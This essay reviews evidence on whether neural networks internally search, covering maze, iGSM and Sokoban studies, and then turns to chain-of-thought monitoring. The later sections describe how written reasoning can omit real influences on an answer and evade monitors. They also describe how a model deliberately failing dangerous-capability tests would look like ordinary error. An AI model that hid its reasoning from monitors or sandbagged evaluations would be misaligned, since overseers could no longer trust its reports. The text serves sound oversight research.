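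A sign of search that works on trace-trained models may still fail on other networks. Trace-trained models learned to write out the steps of a known algorithm, one at a time, in a notation that people designed. A network that learned to search only because searching earned more reward could instead search in its activations, several steps at once, by a rule nobody has described. Trace-trained models are the easy case, so a sign that fails on them deserves little trust elsewhere.

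### Search, heuristics and plans

Here, *heuristic* means any shortcut that a network learns in training, such as a good move for a common pattern of walls, and not just the distance estimate in A*. A network searches if it considers possible future steps when it chooses its next one. The distinction between heuristics and search is not sharp, because a network could treat each corridor as a single step and search only over the junctions, or look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by their appearance.

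*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) makes a stricter distinction between having a plan and searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the activations and if changing the activations changes the actions to match. To count as search, the network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their outcomes and select the best. By this definition, a network that climbs from a leaf to the root of a tree has a plan but does not search, because there is only one path it can take.

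### Nine possible signs

| Sign | What it seems to show | A false alarm or a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like text | The model searches in the text | Swapped-trace models write fluent A* steps for the wrong maze |
| Longer output on harder problems | The model searches for longer when it needs to | A Wilson-trained model sometimes wrote 32,000 tokens on an empty grid |
| Visiting the same states as a known algorithm | The model follows that algorithm | A Countdown model overlapped by at most 0.57 with any of the twelve strategies it learned from |
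| Making the same mistakes as the algorithm | The model has copied its weaknesses too | After reward training, a Countdown model shared fewer mistakes with depth-first search but still wrote a search |
| Choosing the same next step after the same text | The model uses the algorithm's rule | Some models matched their teachers' scores while choosing differently, which only this comparison revealed |
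| Valid steps | The model carries out the algorithm correctly | One bad line in 850 makes a trace invalid |
| Success on harder problems | The model has a general procedure | A swapped-trace model solved 95% of unfamiliar caves without a valid trace |
| The plan changes when someone edits the trace | The plan depends on the trace | Language models followed traces they were given on problems they could solve without one |
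| Probes and interventions on activations | The network stores the search and uses it | Some probes of a Sokoban network predicted well but hardly affected its moves |

The first two signs, fluent search text and long output, are the easiest to measure and the least informative. Next-token training rewards text that looks right, so it should produce fluent search text whether or not the model uses that text to solve the problem. Output length adds little evidence, and on unfamiliar problems a long output may just mean that the model is not getting closer to a solution.

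Comparing the states that a model and a search algorithm visit is better in principle than comparing their answers, but an average overlap hides what the model does on individual problems. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that the model learned the algorithm, because many methods find the right answer to a problem but few fail on the same problems for the same reasons. The comparison needs a second, unrelated algorithm as a control, because some problems are hard for every search algorithm.

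The best behavioural sign is the next step a model chooses after a fixed, correct stretch of text. This isolates single decisions and lets researchers focus on cases where the algorithm and a simple shortcut disagree. Even a perfect match shows only that the model makes the same choices as the algorithm, not that it computes them the same way. All three comparisons also require researchers to guess which algorithm to compare the model with, so a model using a search algorithm that nobody has described would appear not to be searching.

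#### What failure on longer problems means

The length test by Valmeekam and colleagues suggests that a model may fail on harder problems because they need longer traces than it saw in training. The training traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, while the hardest test problems needed 4,000 to 4,500, and the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. Such a failure may therefore not show that the model is only imitating search, although people often read failure on harder problems that way and take success as a sign of a real algorithm.

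If the typical trace length is the middle of each range, a constant error rate per token would have left about 78% of the traces on the hardest problems valid. If the model kept to its usual error rate for the first 3,500 tokens, it must have made errors at about ten times that rate afterward. A model that had learned only the style of A* should make errors throughout, so a jump in errors near the training limit looks more like difficulty with unfamiliar token positions.

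#### Asking a different question about the same problem

Some researchers have proposed a tenth sign, that a model's solution contains no unnecessary steps. They took this as evidence of planning in models trained on iGSM, the artificial school maths problems. Puduppully and colleagues objected that every training question asks for the last quantity in a chain of dependencies, so a model that simply computes towards the end of the chain appears to select what the question needs.

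One test changed which quantity each problem asked for and left the rest of the text the same. The share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Nearly all the extra steps were part of the solution to the original question.

Puduppully and colleagues write that minimality fails under this test. That seems too strong, since more than 90% of the correct answers still contained nothing unnecessary. The model apparently selects steps fairly well, with some bias towards the end of the chain. The test is still good because it distinguishes between two explanations that predict the same output on every ordinary problem.

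### A false alarm: fluent A* text with an unrelated plan

The swapped-trace model trained on Wilson mazes does not search and then read off its answer, though a researcher who saw only its output would naturally conclude that it does. The output opens with a start cell, lists neighbours with their costs, follows corridors into dead ends, jumps back to older cells and finally gives a path, which is correct five times out of six. Comparing the trace with the maze quickly reveals the problem, because the trace typically starts from the wrong cell. Free-form reasoning often can't be checked against anything so definite.

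A less obvious false alarm can occur when the trace is about the right problem. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model only on correct solutions with up to 15 operations, then checked the traces that came with its correct answers.

| Operations needed | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces contained no error that a reader could find without checking the problem. Their grammar and arithmetic were correct, but nearly all had a step that used the wrong quantity. A correct answer after an invalid trace doesn't always point to hidden reasoning, because multiplying by zero removes the effect of any earlier mistake, and a flawed solution sometimes reaches the right number by luck.

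A model that writes a perfect trace may not rely on it to find the solution. The copy of Qwen3-8B trained on correct traces wrote only valid traces for Wilson mazes, but the copy trained on solutions alone solved them almost as well without writing any traces. The first copy might also have found the path internally. Inspecting its traces could not show whether it did, because they contain no errors, but editing them might.

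### A miss: good answers with no trace

Dualformer's fast mode presents the opposite problem, because the model does well on large mazes without writing a trace. Most of the signs in the table therefore don't apply. A monitor that looked for written search would report that the model doesn't search, but the output isn't enough to show that.

The network could produce the same path in at least three ways. It may explore several routes in its activations before its first move. It may match arrangements of walls to similar ones in its training mazes and reproduce the way the path went there. Or it may run a procedure that solves mazes without comparing routes, such as filling in dead ends until only the path remains.

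Accuracy on unfamiliar mazes would help to distinguish recall from search and dead-end filling, but the clearest evidence would be information in the network's activations about the routes it rejected. If the network searched, its activations before the first move should contain branches that don't appear in the answer, along with some sign of how promising they are. If it recalled a pattern, they might contain only the route. Dead-end filling would also leave information about rejected cells, but this should spread inwards from the dead ends rather than outwards from the start.

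Lengthening the wrong branches would also help distinguish search from recall. A search of limited depth should fail on long branches, while recall should be less affected because it depends mainly on how familiar the maze looks. However, success on long branches would not show that a network had memorised anything, since one that doubles its reach with every layer could still search them.

### A Sokoban network that never saw a trace

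Researchers have looked for internal search most thoroughly in a network that uses no text. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that learned Sokoban purely from reward. It is recurrent, meaning that its internal state carries over from one move to the next. It has 1.29 million parameters and receives each four-box, 10×10 level as a small image. Its three layers run three times before every move.

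Researchers trained linear probes on the activations of a game-playing network to predict what would happen later in the game. The best probe predicted which way the boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. The researchers then altered the activations to change each probe's prediction, and counted how often the network's actions changed to match.

| What the probe predicts | Predictive score (F1) | Interventions that worked, on average |
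|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and wrong predictions. Testing only prediction would give a false positive for the third probe. The network contains information about the next box, but changing its activations along the probe's direction almost never changes which box moves.

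The box-direction probe's success is strong evidence of a plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues found little evidence of search in their strict sense. They could not find a representation of how good each plan was. Extra computation before the first move helped the network solve more levels, especially those with long solutions, but the benefit did not correlate with the number of states A* expands. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate and compare several plans.

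Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later took the same network apart in more detail. They found that particular channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, store moves directly. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a plan in these channels in four steps:

1. It activates squares next to the boxes and the targets.
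2. It extends these short paths a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few moves, so that another path can take over.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the others.

The third step is a form of backtracking, although it looks nothing like a backtracking line in a written trace. To check that the channels matter, the researchers erased the information stored in 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. They also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40×40 level.

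Whether this is search depends on the fourth step. Paths compete, but the strength of an activation may or may not estimate how good a path is. The network searches under the looser definition, because it works out future moves and discards some before it acts, but whether it meets the strict definition is still unresolved. Comparing the network only with A* would have missed this mechanism. The direct analysis also found causal effects that the probes had understated. Changing the player's channels redirected the player in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe by its most favourable count.

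### Should anyone rely on written reasoning?

The practical dispute is about *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Some developers monitor this text by having a second model flag signs of misbehaviour. If the text is only a by-product, as in the swapped-trace models, monitoring could give false reassurance.

In *Position*, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which ran the swapped-trace experiments, argues against relying on traces. The group says traces could become less readable as models train further on correct answers. The paper also describes a study in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted the answer more whether or not it was correct. The group recommends checking answers with independent verifiers and letting developers train the intermediate text purely for accuracy, even if it stops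 resembling language.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) present the other view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, on behalf of researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organisations. They give two reasons why a model's text might reveal its reasoning. The model may tend to write its reasoning down, though they consider this tendency unreliable. Or it may have to write it down, because the task needs more sequential steps than its layers can perform. They add that people can currently understand this text by default, because models learn from human language.

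The maze experiments conflict with this argument less than they seem to, because swapped-trace models solve 30×30 mazes internally. They didn't need the written search, so Korbak and colleagues would not expect it to be reliable. On long iGSM problems, models with irrelevant traces did little better than guessing, as their argument predicts. But the invalid traces at 23 operations show that even text a model needs can contain steps that don't justify the answer.

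#### How much can a model do without writing?

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned the argument about layers into a measurement, *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They found upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a tool that calculates them for other networks. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a version of the measure that developers can calculate before training. Across models with published weights, depth measured this way mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

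A limit on serial depth restricts how many steps can follow one another, but not how many states a network can consider at once. For example, the padding construction for Wilson mazes needs few layers but an enormous number of blank tokens. A model with modest serial depth could therefore search widely without writing anything, at least on problems where the work can run in parallel.

#### Evidence from language models

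OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a monitor could predict properties of a model's behaviour in 24 environments. In almost every one, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Exceptions included one test of flattery towards users, where monitoring worked very poorly.

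OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability still needs to be checked repeatedly, because in the maze experiments, errors in the Searchformer-style model's trace predicted plan failure much less reliably after GRPO.

The OpenAI tests measure whether a model's text predicts what it will do, which is what a monitor needs, while *Position*, from Kambhampati's group, examines whether the text logically leads to the answer. A trace with a few illegal lines fails the logical test but can still reveal which route a model is considering. However, successful prediction shows a correlation that could break when training or the task changes.

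More recent evidence weakens the claim that necessary reasoning is safe to rely on. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave language models difficult classification problems, such as diagnosing patients from their records. They looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without written reasoning. They then compared how often it gave that answer with a piece of information in the record ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$). The share of these answers that must owe something to the information is at least

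$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 38% of the time without it, then $R$ is 24%. A monitorable text should mention the influence of the patient's sex at least that often. On the medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

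Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need the text for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while something else affects the answer without passing through the text. Countdown traces have the same gap because they are designed to leave out the heuristic. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only when what the monitor looks for itself requires many consecutive steps, but they have not yet tested this.

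Checking answers independently, as *Position* recommends, works well for mazes, where a short program can confirm that a path is legal. It works less well when the concern is why a model gave an answer. If a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, and a verifier would only confirm that they are wrong. Incriminating text in the model's chain of thought would then be valuable evidence, even if monitors often missed it. Harmless-looking text is much weaker evidence of safety, and Korbak and colleagues warn against treating it as proof. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls monitorability fragile and recommends that developers measure it when they decide what to build and release.

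### An order for the tests

A researcher who suspects that a network has learned to search could start with tests that need only its output, then examine its activations.

1. Choose a definition of search, then try each test on networks where the right verdict is known. These should include a swapped-trace model, a network with weights that carry out a search exactly, and an untrained network.

2. Make the model answer without writing anything, after a little training on direct answers so that the format is familiar. If accuracy collapses, the text probably does necessary work. If it doesn't, the text alone can't show where the answer comes from.

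3. Give the model correct partial traces and compare its next step with the choices of several algorithms and simple shortcuts. The useful cases are those where these disagree, such as a jump back to an old branch.

4. Change one feature of the problem at a time, such as loops, open space or the question asked. Keep the output within the lengths seen in training, so that unfamiliar token positions don't cause the failures.

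5. Edit the trace in a way that is legal and should change the plan, and make a second edit that should not. If the plan responds only to the first, it depends on the content of the trace.

6. Probe the activations for rejected options and their estimated values, both before the model starts writing and at each choice. Then alter what the probes found and see whether the model chooses differently.

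7. Write the suspected rule as a program and use it to predict the model's choices on new problems, including choices that turn out badly. A rule that predicts no better than the best shortcut from the third test has not identified a search.
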